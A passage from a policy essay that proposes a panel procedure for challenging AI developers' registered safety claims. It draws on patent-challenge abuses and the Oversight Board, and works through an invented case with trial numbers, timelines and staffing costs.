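A challenger should be free to withdraw before the challenge is admitted, because even an honest challenger may find a mistake in her own work. After admission, the panel should decide whether to continue and should keep the evidence already filed. The developer should not be allowed to pay the challenger to withdraw.

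The drawback of this rule is that the chemist could not accept a quick deal in which the developer repaid her $20,000 and went on advertising the 99% figure. But the panel could approve a settlement that corrected the register entry, and she could still recover her costs from the public fund.

### Kyle Bass's drug-patent petitions

In 2015, the hedge fund manager Kyle Bass began filing IPR petitions through the Coalition for Affordable Drugs. He filed more than 30, mostly against patents on expensive medicines. He argued that weak patents kept drug prices high, but he could also profit by short selling, which means borrowing a company's shares, selling them and buying them back for less if the price falls.

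Hedge fund manager Kyle Bass challenged drug patents while betting that the patent holders' shares would fall. His first target was Acorda Therapeutics, which made a drug that helps people with multiple sclerosis walk. Its shares fell by nearly 10% on the day the first petition became public. *Attack of the Shorting Bass* (2015), by J. Gregory Sidak and Jeremy Skog, tested whether the strategy could make money. It used an event study, which compares a share's movement after news with the movement expected from the wider market. The reaction varied across companies, so a short seller could not count on a fall like Acorda's each time.

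Celgene, another target, asked the patent board to dismiss Bass's petitions as an abuse of process. The board refused in September 2015, reasoning that most patent owners and challengers seek profit and that this motive is not itself abusive. It later invalidated claims in two Celgene patents, and the Federal Circuit upheld those rulings in 2019.

The board upheld four of Acorda's patents in March 2017, but a federal court invalidated the same four later that month in Acorda's suit against makers of generic drugs. Bass's motive for challenging the patents was a poor guide to whether they were valid.

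### Delay through pre-grant oppositions in India

In India, anyone can oppose a patent application after its publication and before the patent office grants it. The office cannot grant the patent while an opposition is pending, so a rival benefits from the delay even if it loses. The law does not limit the number of opponents, so a company can arrange for someone to file a new opposition just as the office finishes with the last one. In 2020, the Bombay High Court criticised the use of stand-ins to file one opposition after another.

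Novartis applied in 2007 for an Indian patent covering its heart drug Entresto, faced several pre-grant oppositions and got the patent only in December 2022. By then, most of the patent's 20-year term had passed, because the term runs from the filing date. But the Indian patent office revoked the patent in September 2025 after a further opposition, which suggests that at least some of the earlier objections deserved a hearing.

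Patient groups have used the same procedure successfully. The Cancer Patients Aid Association opposed a Novartis patent application on the leukaemia drug Gleevec. India's patent office rejected it in 2006, and the Supreme Court upheld the rejection in 2013. Generic versions sold for less than a tenth of Novartis's price.

In 2019, two tuberculosis survivors, Nandita Venkatesan of India and Phumeza Tisile of South Africa, opposed Johnson & Johnson's application for a further patent on the drug bedaquiline. Both women had lost their hearing as a side effect of older treatments. India's patent office rejected the application in March 2023, which allowed generic versions from that July instead of 2027.

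India tightened its patent opposition rules in 2024. Opponents now pay a filing fee, and an official first decides whether an opposition has enough merit to proceed. Patient groups objected that officials might use this step to dismiss sound oppositions. A company that wants to delay a rival's valuable drug patent will hardly notice the fee, so the change may deter patient groups more than companies.

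The European patent system avoids most of this problem because opponents can file only after a patent is granted. An AI procedure should similarly never delay a model's release simply because someone files a challenge.

### Abuse by the owners of claims

Patent owners can also escape a ruling by withdrawing the challenged patent. In October 2024, the European Commission fined the drug maker Teva €462.6 million for abusing its dominant position with the multiple sclerosis drug Copaxone. The Commission found that Teva had obtained a series of overlapping patents, known as divisionals, and had then withdrawn some of them when they seemed likely to be revoked, so competitors had to start again against the next patent with no ruling from the last case to rely on. The Commission also found that Teva had spread misleading information about a competing medicine. Teva appealed.

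An AI developer could do the same by withdrawing the 99% claim a week before the ruling and registering a nearly identical one. Withdrawal should therefore end a case only if the developer admits in the register that its evidence did not support the claim. Otherwise the panel should finish the case, and its ruling should apply to any new entry that relies on the same test.

Having to challenge many separate claims would also raise a challenger's costs. Suppose the developer splits the 99% claim into 50 entries, one for each combination of product and language. The chemist should be able to challenge all the entries that rely on the same test in one filing, for one fee. If the developer answers with 100,000 pages of logs, the panel should require it to identify the pages that support its answer.

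Developers might also hold back amendments or evidence until the challenger has no time to reply. The requirement to file all fallback wordings, at most three, with the main response deals with late amendments. The panel should exclude late evidence that helps the developer unless the developer could not have produced it earlier. It should always admit late evidence that hurts the developer, since the developer would otherwise gain by hiding it until after the deadline.

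Owners can also use lawsuits to pressure people who would win in court but cannot afford to fight the case. In 2026 the Federal Circuit upheld an award of more than $200,000 against a patent company, VDPP, and its lawyer for repeatedly filing suits just to force settlements, according to Clark Hill's *NPE Attorney Liable for Defendant's Attorney Fees* (2026).

AI critics face similar pressure. In 2025, during its lawsuit with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised it, including the Midas Project and Encode, for information about their funding and communications. Encode had publicly supported part of Musk's case, and OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk or other competitors were backing the groups. The groups called the demands intimidation.

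Under the disclosure rule proposed earlier, challengers would already have told the panel who funds them. A developer that suspects a hidden backer should have to ask the panel to investigate, instead of demanding a small group's private messages. The law should also let courts quickly dismiss a suit brought to punish someone for filing a challenge, and make the developer pay the challenger's legal costs. California has such a rule for lawsuits over speech on public issues.

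### Rivals at a launch and investors betting on a fall

A rival could file 30 objections on the day a competitor launches a model. At $5,000 each, the lowest fee proposed for companies, they would cost $150,000, which is small compared with a large contract. Customers might hesitate, and the developer's engineers would have to spend the next two weeks preparing replies.

The register should show a claim as under challenge only after the panel has admitted the challenge, which may take up to 30 days. The panel should also combine the 30 objections and give the developer one timetable for answering them. A rival could still announce its filing to the press, but only under its own name.

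Delaying the public mark also means that a hospital consulting the register could go up to a month without learning of a sound challenge. If the evidence points to serious danger, the gatekeeper should decide within days whether to admit the challenge.

Investors are harder to deter with fees. If an investor sells $20 million of a developer's shares short and the price falls by 5%, the investor makes $1 million before costs. The price may fall months before the ruling. A challenge to one safety claim would probably have little effect on the share price of a company as large as Alphabet, but it could have more effect on that of a company that does little except develop models.

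Barring short sellers would exclude people who can afford expensive tests and have a reason to look for errors. Bass's successful petitions against Celgene show that short sellers can be right. An AI panel should instead make every commercial challenger disclose any financial position that would gain if the developer's shares fell. It should publish that position when it announces the challenge, so that other investors can consider the motive. Securities law can deal with anyone who knowingly spreads false information to move a price.

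### Petitions mass-produced with AI

Software projects that invite outsiders to report security flaws have already had to cope with mass-produced reports, which AI tools have made easy to write. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, ended its cash rewards at the end of January 2026. The share of reports that described real flaws had once been above 15% but fell below 5% in 2025. Stenberg hoped that ending the rewards would remove the reason to send invented reports, but it also took a reward away from researchers who had found dozens of real flaws since 2019.

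The quality of AI-assisted reports then improved quickly. By the spring, Stenberg was describing a flood of reports, many of them very good. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for Linux, said his team had received two or three a week about two years earlier and was now getting five to ten a day. Most of the recent ones were correct, and the team had to bring in more people to deal with them.

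A panel for AI claims should prepare for large numbers of both invented and legitimate challenges. The refundable fee would make invented challenges expensive, as the earlier example of 1,000 weak filings showed, but it would do little to slow filings that deserved admission. If ten plausible challenges arrived each day and each took one person a day to screen, the panel would need ten people just for screening.

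If a test is safe to repeat, the challenger should submit a script that the panel's office can run automatically. For a claim about solving coding tasks, this could replace a day of reading with a few minutes of computing. A script would not work for the chemist's challenge, because the panel should not generate nerve-agent instructions without precautions. The office should also group filings that report the same fault, hear the best-documented one first and apply the result to the others.

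Repaying challengers' costs, as proposed, could encourage mass filing. Repayment should cover only documented spending, so someone who spent $40 on computing would get $40. A limit of perhaps five open challenges per person or organisation would also help. Some productive researchers would have to wait to file more, so the office should be able to lift the limit for people whose earlier challenges were sound.

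### Candour and cost orders

US rules require everyone in an IPR to act with candour and good faith. For AI claims, a duty of candour should require challengers to report all relevant tests they ran, including unsuccessful ones. The chemist based her challenge on 60 usable answers from 300 requests. If she had sent 30,000 requests and reported only the 300 that suited her, the same 60 answers would amount to a failure rate of 0.2%, well within the developer's claim.

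The duty should also apply to the developer. Each side should sign a statement that its account is complete. If a party signs a false statement, the panel should be able to order that party to pay the other side's costs.

| Abuse | Main remedy | Cost to honest challengers |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating a failed challenge | Estoppel for the loser; new evidence from others | A tester who filed too early may lose a good argument |
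| Filing to collect a payment | Panel may continue; no payment for withdrawal | Less freedom to settle privately |
| Filing to move a share price | Disclosure of financial positions | Investors reveal their trading strategy |
| Filing to delay or disrupt a launch | No automatic delay; joined cases; mark only after admission | Users may learn of a real fault later |
| Mass filing | Refundable fee, automated tests and a limit on open cases | Prolific researchers may have to wait |
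| Withdrawing or splitting claims to avoid a ruling | Ruling covers every entry based on the same test | None, though cases may become larger |
| Retaliation against critics | Early dismissal of lawsuits, with costs against the developer | None |

The risk of a cost order can deter honest challengers. Suppose the chemist thinks she has a 5% chance of having to pay the developer's $100,000 defence costs even though she has acted honestly. That adds $5,000 to the expected cost of a $20,000 challenge, and many researchers could not risk the full bill. The panel should therefore order costs only for dishonesty, deliberate delay or an attempt to sell the outcome, and never simply because a challenger was wrong. A company that breaks these rules should pay the other side's full costs plus a penalty tied to what it stood to gain.

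## A model procedure, worked through with numbers

The choices in the earlier sections fit into thirteen rules. A regulator could impose all of them by law, but even without a regulator, a laboratory could adopt most of them by signing a contract with an outside panel.

### The regulator's version

1. On release day, a large developer registers every capability rating and safeguard claim that it used to justify the release. Anyone may nominate another published sentence, which the developer must register in testable form or withdraw within 14 days.
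2. Anyone except the developer and people acting for it may challenge an entry while it is live and for 90 days after it expires. Challengers disclose their backers, any bet on the developer's shares and every relevant test they ran.
3. Individuals, researchers and nonprofits pay $500, refunded on admission. Companies pay $5,000 to $25,000.
4. One panel member admits any challenge that identifies an entry, says which part is wrong or too unclear to test, and gives evidence or reasons that could change the result. The member may refuse a challenge that meets this test only if it repeats an earlier one without new evidence or if the developer has already withdrawn the claim as wrong.
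5. Three other members, drawn at random from those without a conflict of interest, decide the case.
6. Within seven days of admission, the developer hands over the evidence it had when it published the claim, including contrary results. An expert whom the panel approves reads the confidential parts for the challenger.
7. Once the challenger has raised serious doubt, the developer must show that the claim is more likely true than false.
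8. The panel upholds the claim, rewords it, marks it unproven or withdraws it, and may also refer the case to the regulator. Corrections take effect at once.
9. If a failed claim helped to justify a release, the developer has 14 days to justify the release without it, add a safeguard or restrict the dangerous function.
10. The panel publishes every ruling with reasons, and gives each redaction a date for review.
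11. Either side may appeal within 14 days, and three new members decide within 30 more.
12. Nobody may pay a challenger to withdraw. The panel may finish a case after either side pulls out, and its ruling covers any new entry based on the same test.
13. A levy on large developers funds the panel and repays the costs of noncommercial challengers, up to a cap, once the panel admits their challenge.

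Some details come from proposals for other settings. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) recommends that an authority's silence not count as a denial, so a challenge goes forward if the gatekeeper misses the deadline. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) would let parties contest a decision to withhold dangerous material, the independence of the people who made that decision, and continued withholding past the review date. The panel should allow all three objections.

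*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar review for papers at a leading AI conference. Authors who cannot show their evidence even in confidence could still mention a claim, but could not use it to argue that a model is safe to release. That limit belongs in rule 8. The paper's conflict-of-interest rule is harder to copy, because it excludes anyone who has co-written a paper with the other side in the past five years, and AI papers can have dozens of authors. The audit proposal by Brundage and colleagues, for example, has 48. A two-year bar on paid work and close collaboration would leave more people to choose from.

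### The laboratory's version

A laboratory cannot tax its rivals or stop another company from suing a challenger. It can give up control over its own cases, and four terms in the contract would make that credible:

| Promise | Term that makes it hard to break |
|---|---|
| Outside panel members | An independent trust appoints them for fixed terms, and the laboratory cannot remove them |
| Binding deadlines | If the laboratory misses one, the register marks its claim "unproven" automatically |
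| Published rulings | The panel publishes on its own website and decides which redactions to accept |
| No power to block a filing | The panel runs the filing page and the register, and must rule on every challenge it admits |

The closest existing model is the Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews Meta's decisions about posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) urges AI companies to create similar bodies with irrevocable funding, staggered terms and published reasons. Yoshino and Lemos are members of the Board, so they have an interest in the model's reputation. The Board's record also shows the model's weak points.

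Making funding irrevocable protects only the money that the company has already paid. Meta considered whether to abandon the Board before giving it $13 million in new funding, according to a Reuters report cited by Social Media Today. A laboratory should therefore pay three years' costs at the start and top up the trust each year. It should also be required to give a year's notice before leaving and to finish every pending case.

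The Oversight Board also chooses its cases. It received 558,235 appeals in 2024 and issued 65 decisions, according to its *2024 Annual Report* (2025). A panel with the same freedom might avoid the claims that mattered most to its funder, so the contract requires the panel to rule on every admitted challenge.

Meta must obey the Board's decisions on individual posts, but only has to respond publicly to its wider recommendations within 60 days. A laboratory could similarly promise to treat corrections to the register as binding and to respond publicly within 14 days to advice on restricting the model. This is weaker than the regulator's version because nobody could force the laboratory to restrict the model.

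### An invented claim: the register entry

Suppose a developer writes in a system card, "Model X gives no meaningful help with task Y to a user without training." Task Y is planning a harmless laboratory procedure that requires the same skills as a dangerous one. The developer registers the claim on release day:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact wording | "Model X gives no meaningful help with task Y to a user without training." |
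| Model version | Model X 1.0 with its public safeguards |
| Threat | An adult with no biology education beyond secondary school, working alone |
| Threshold | The model raises the share of people who complete the task by less than 10 percentage points over internet search, counting the top of the 95% confidence interval |
| Test conditions | Six hours to write a plan; two of three biologists, who do not know which tools the person used, must judge that it would work |
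| Evidence | Sealed report on a trial with 400 people; public summary of the method |
| Date | 1 March 2027 |
| Expiry | 1 September 2027, or earlier if the model or safeguards change |

The threshold uses the top of the interval because a small trial can miss a large effect. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 novices had eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Among those who could use AI models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet.

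The difference was not statistically significant, but the confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial therefore could not rule out that AI had more than doubled a novice's chance of success. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A developer with such data could truthfully write "no significant difference", but "no meaningful help" would go beyond the evidence.

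An eight-week laboratory study would also use up most of the time the panel has to rule. Computer-based work can take just as long. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), ten people without science backgrounds spent two months on written and multiple-choice tasks. A six-hour planning task is quick enough to repeat, but it cannot show whether someone could carry out the plan.

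### The petition and the screening decision

On 1 April, a biology teacher files a challenge. Her petition has five pages and five exhibits, the limits for the National Advertising Division's fast track. She disputes one field, the test conditions, because she thinks the developer's participants did not know how to question the model.

She reports two small trials. In the first, 3 of 20 untrained volunteers completed the task with Model X. In the second, 20 others used the model with a two-page guide to writing prompts, which she had found on a public forum and which contains no biology. Seven succeeded, compared with 2 of 20 who used internet search alone. If the guide and the model made no difference, a gap at least that large in their favour would appear about 6% of the time.

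The developer replies on day 10 that the guide is a form of training, so the challenger's second trial falls outside the claim. On day 21, the gatekeeper admits the challenge, explaining in writing that a 25-point rise would exceed the 10-point threshold if it held up, and that the panel should decide what "training" means. The gatekeeper refuses the challenger's request for the urgent track because the trial was small and minor errors by two people could change its result.

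### The confidential results and the rerun

The developer delivers its file on day 28. In its trial, 20 of 200 people completed the task with internet search (10%) and 24 of 200 did so with Model X (12%). The rise is 2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −4.1 to 8.1, so the developer met its own threshold.

The teacher's expert accepts the count. But according to the logs, the typical participant sent the model four messages in six hours, and nobody had explained how to use it. By comparison, Hong and colleagues gave every participant four hours of training in using AI models, and those in the AI group averaged 23 prompts a day. Even then, many had trouble getting accurate answers. After reading the expert's report, the panel seriously doubts whether the developer's test showed what a determined novice could do.

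In its main response on day 49, the developer offers one fallback wording, limited to people who question the model "in their own words". The panel orders a neutral laboratory to rerun the test with 450 new people in three equal groups. The results arrive on day 84:

| Group | Completed the task | Rise over internet search (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Internet search only | 15 of 150 (10%) | – |
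| Model X, no guide | 19 of 150 (13%) | 2.7 points (−4.5 to 9.8) |
| Model X with the prompting guide | 42 of 150 (28%) | 18 points (9.4 to 26.6) |

The group without the guide reproduces the developer's result, so the developer cannot blame the other group's higher success rate on different volunteers or more generous graders.

### The ruling and the narrowed claim

The panel rules on 15 July, day 105. It finds that "without training" meant without training in biology, because the entry defined the user that way. A novice who uses a public guide with no biology in it still counts as untrained. With the guide, Model X raised the success rate by an estimated 18 points over internet search, so the original claim is more likely false than true.

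The panel accepts the developer's fallback wording but adds a second sentence. The register now reads: "Model X raises an untrained user's chance of completing task Y by less than 10 percentage points if the user questions it in their own words. With a two-page prompting guide, 28% of untrained users completed the task, compared with 10% using internet search alone." The original sentence stays visible beside the revised entry.

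Vishwarupe and colleagues give an invented example in which a panel upholds a claim about dangerous capabilities but notes, among other gaps, that the test left out the tools that let a model act as an agent. A caveat is enough when nobody knows whether the missing condition matters. In this section's example, the rerun showed that the missing condition mattered, so adding a caveat without changing the claim would have misled readers.

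The developer had used the claim to justify the release, so within 14 days it adds a filter that blocks detailed planning for procedures like task Y and registers a new claim about the filtered model. The correction also applies to Model X 1.1, which the developer had released on 1 June based on the same trial. The ruling includes the conditions under which it holds, as Brundage and colleagues recommend for audit findings. It covers six-hour planning with these model versions, but not laboratory work.

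### The day count

| Step | Standard track | Urgent track |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge filed | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| Developer's first reply | 10 | 2 |
| Decision on admission | 21 | 3 |
| Evidence file delivered | 28 | 7 |
| Expert's report | 42 | 14 |
| Developer's main response | 49 | 18 |
| Provisional ruling | – | 21 |
| Rerun finished | 84 | 56 |
| Hearing | 91 | 63 |
| Final ruling | 105 | 75 |
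| Last day to appeal | 119 | 89 |
| Appeal decided | 149 | 119 |

In the invented case, an appeal would end by 28 August, four days before the entry expires. A dispute that depends only on published text skips the expert and the rerun, and should end by day 51.

The urgent track is for evidence of serious and immediate danger. The provisional ruling can mark a claim "unproven" and alert the regulator, but the panel can call the claim false only after the full process. Meta's Oversight Board has comparable targets of 90 days for standard decisions and between 48 hours and 30 days for expedited ones, according to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board will take on more cases and make decisions faster*. Meta refers the Board's expedited cases, but in an AI procedure any challenger should be able to ask for the urgent track.

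### How many reviewers the panel needs

Nobody has run such a procedure, so every input below is an assumption:

| Quantity | Few challenges | Many challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Developers (assumed) | 8 | 8 |
| Releases per developer each year (assumed) | 6 | 6 |
| Claims per release (assumed) | 25 | 25 |
| Registered claims a year | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Share challenged (assumed) | 4% | 20% |
| Share of challenges admitted (assumed) | 40% | 40% |
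| Cases a year | 19 | 96 |
| Hours per case (assumed) | 600 | 600 |
| Hours per reviewer each year (assumed) | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| **Full-time reviewers** | **7** | **36** |

The 4% is close to Europe's opposition rate before 2017, and the 40% is close to the recent American institution rate. The American rate reflects many discretionary refusals that the model rules forbid, so an AI panel would probably admit a larger share of challenges. If it admitted 75%, it would need more reviewers: between 13 and 14 if there were few challenges, and 68 if there were many.

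The 600 hours fit a case like the teacher's. Three panel members might spend 60 hours each, three graders 75 hours each on 450 plans, the expert 45 hours, and the staff and laboratory 150 hours between them. Barrett and colleagues' review of DeepMind's safety case included no new experiments and took about four person-months, or some 530 hours if we assume the same working year. Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate that a panel would need only 40 to 60 hours to review a paper's confidential evidence. If half the cases took 60 hours and the rest 600, four reviewers could handle the 19 cases.

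A pool of 50 part-time members could do the work of seven full-time reviewers if each member worked about 29 days a year. At the 20% challenge rate, each would have to work 144 days, which few people with another job could manage. The regulator would then need permanent reviewers as well.

Suppose an hour of review costs $150. A 600-hour case then costs $90,000, and the panel needs $1.7 million a year if there are few challenges or $8.6 million if there are many. Paying 450 participants $250 each for the rerun would add $112,500, which is more than the review itself costs.

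Comparable bodies suggest that these figures are more likely too low than too high:

- The National Advertising Division charges companies up to $82,950 for a complex case, and its fees cover only some of its administrative costs.
- Meta committed at least $30 million a year to the Oversight Board in 2024, according to Reuters figures cited by Tolomia (2026), although the Board's own report describes $30 million as one contribution. If the Board spent that much in 2024, each of its 65 decisions cost about $460,000. The money also paid for policy work and for sorting the appeals, and 31 of the decisions were short summaries.
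- The US patent office expected to spend $90 million on patent trials and appeals in fiscal 2025, according to AIPLA's *Setting and Adjusting Patent & Trademark Fees During Fiscal Year 2025* (2024). That includes appeals against examiners' rejections, so it does not give a cost per challenge.

### Signs that the procedure is failing

An independent statistician should publish the following measures each year. The warning levels are starting points, to be revised after the pilot.

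| Sign | Measure | Warning level |
|---|---|---|
| No filings | Challenges per 100 registered claims | Below 1 |
| Filings only from rivals | Share of challenges from researchers, nonprofits and individuals | Below one-third |
| Shrinking registers | Claims per release, compared with the developer's first year | Down 20% |
| Vaguer claims | Share of entries for which two outside testers independently design the same pass-or-fail test | Down 10 percentage points |
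| Late rulings | Share of rulings issued after the model's retirement | Above 10% |
| One-sided results | Share of rulings that change the entry | Below 10% or above 90% |

Some of these signs can have innocent causes. A register may shrink because a developer released a smaller model, so the statistician should also count the safety claims in the system card that are missing from the register. If that count grows while the register shrinks, the developer is probably avoiding challenges.

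When there are few cases, one-sided results can occur by chance. If challengers win 70% of cases in the long run, they would still win at least 17 of 19 in about one year out of 20. The statistician should therefore combine two or three years of results before concluding that the panel is biased or the admission test too strict.

Appeal rates are a weaker guide. Parties appealed 8% of the National Advertising Division's decisions in 2024, down from 13% in 2023, according to Kilpatrick's *NAD 2024 Annual Report*. The fall could mean that losing parties found the rulings fairer, or that they no longer thought an appeal worth the money.

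A lack of filings is the hardest sign to interpret, and only the random reviews proposed earlier can show whether the unchallenged claims are sound.

### A pilot with random reviews

The pilot should run for a year with three developers. Under the same assumptions, they would register 450 claims and face 18 challenges, and the panel would admit about seven of those challenges. The organisers should also draw 60 claims at random on the day of registration, while the models are still available to test, and replace any that an outsider later challenges.

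For each of the 60, the organisers pay a team by the hour to act as the challenger, so the team gains nothing by exaggerating a fault. The organisers do not tell the panel which challengers are volunteers, though panel members may sometimes guess.

The National Advertising Division starts 20% to 25% of its cases itself, and it increased its monitoring of AI claims in 2025, according to the National Law Review's *NAD Signals Increased Scrutiny of AI Advertising Claims* (2026). But it picks advertisements that raise particular concerns, such as those aimed at children, so its results, unlike those from a random draw, cannot be used to estimate how many ordinary advertisements are false.

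Suppose 6 of the 60 claims fail. The best estimate is that 10% of unchallenged claims are wrong, or about 43 of 432, with a 95% confidence interval of 16 to 89. If the panel cannot reach a verdict on four other claims, the organisers should report both 10% and 17%, the rate if all four are wrong.

Reviewers will also miss some errors. To estimate how many, the developers could prepare ten extra claims with deliberate errors, which the organisers would mix into the teams' work but never publish. If the teams find eight of the ten, they are probably missing about a fifth of the real errors too, and the estimated error rate rises from 10% to 12.5%. Ten planted errors allow only a rough correction, but without them, the errors a careless team missed would make the register look more reliable than it is.

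At an assumed 200 hours each, the random reviews would take 12,000 hours, or seven and a half full-time reviewers. That is about as much as a year of challenges against all eight developers would take. Drawing 30 claims would halve the work, but if three failed, the interval would run from 2% to 27%.

If challenged claims fail far more often than randomly chosen ones, outsiders are good at finding errors and the procedure should be expanded. If both groups fail at about the same rate, the outsiders' choice of targets adds little, and a regulator would do better to spend the money on random audits.
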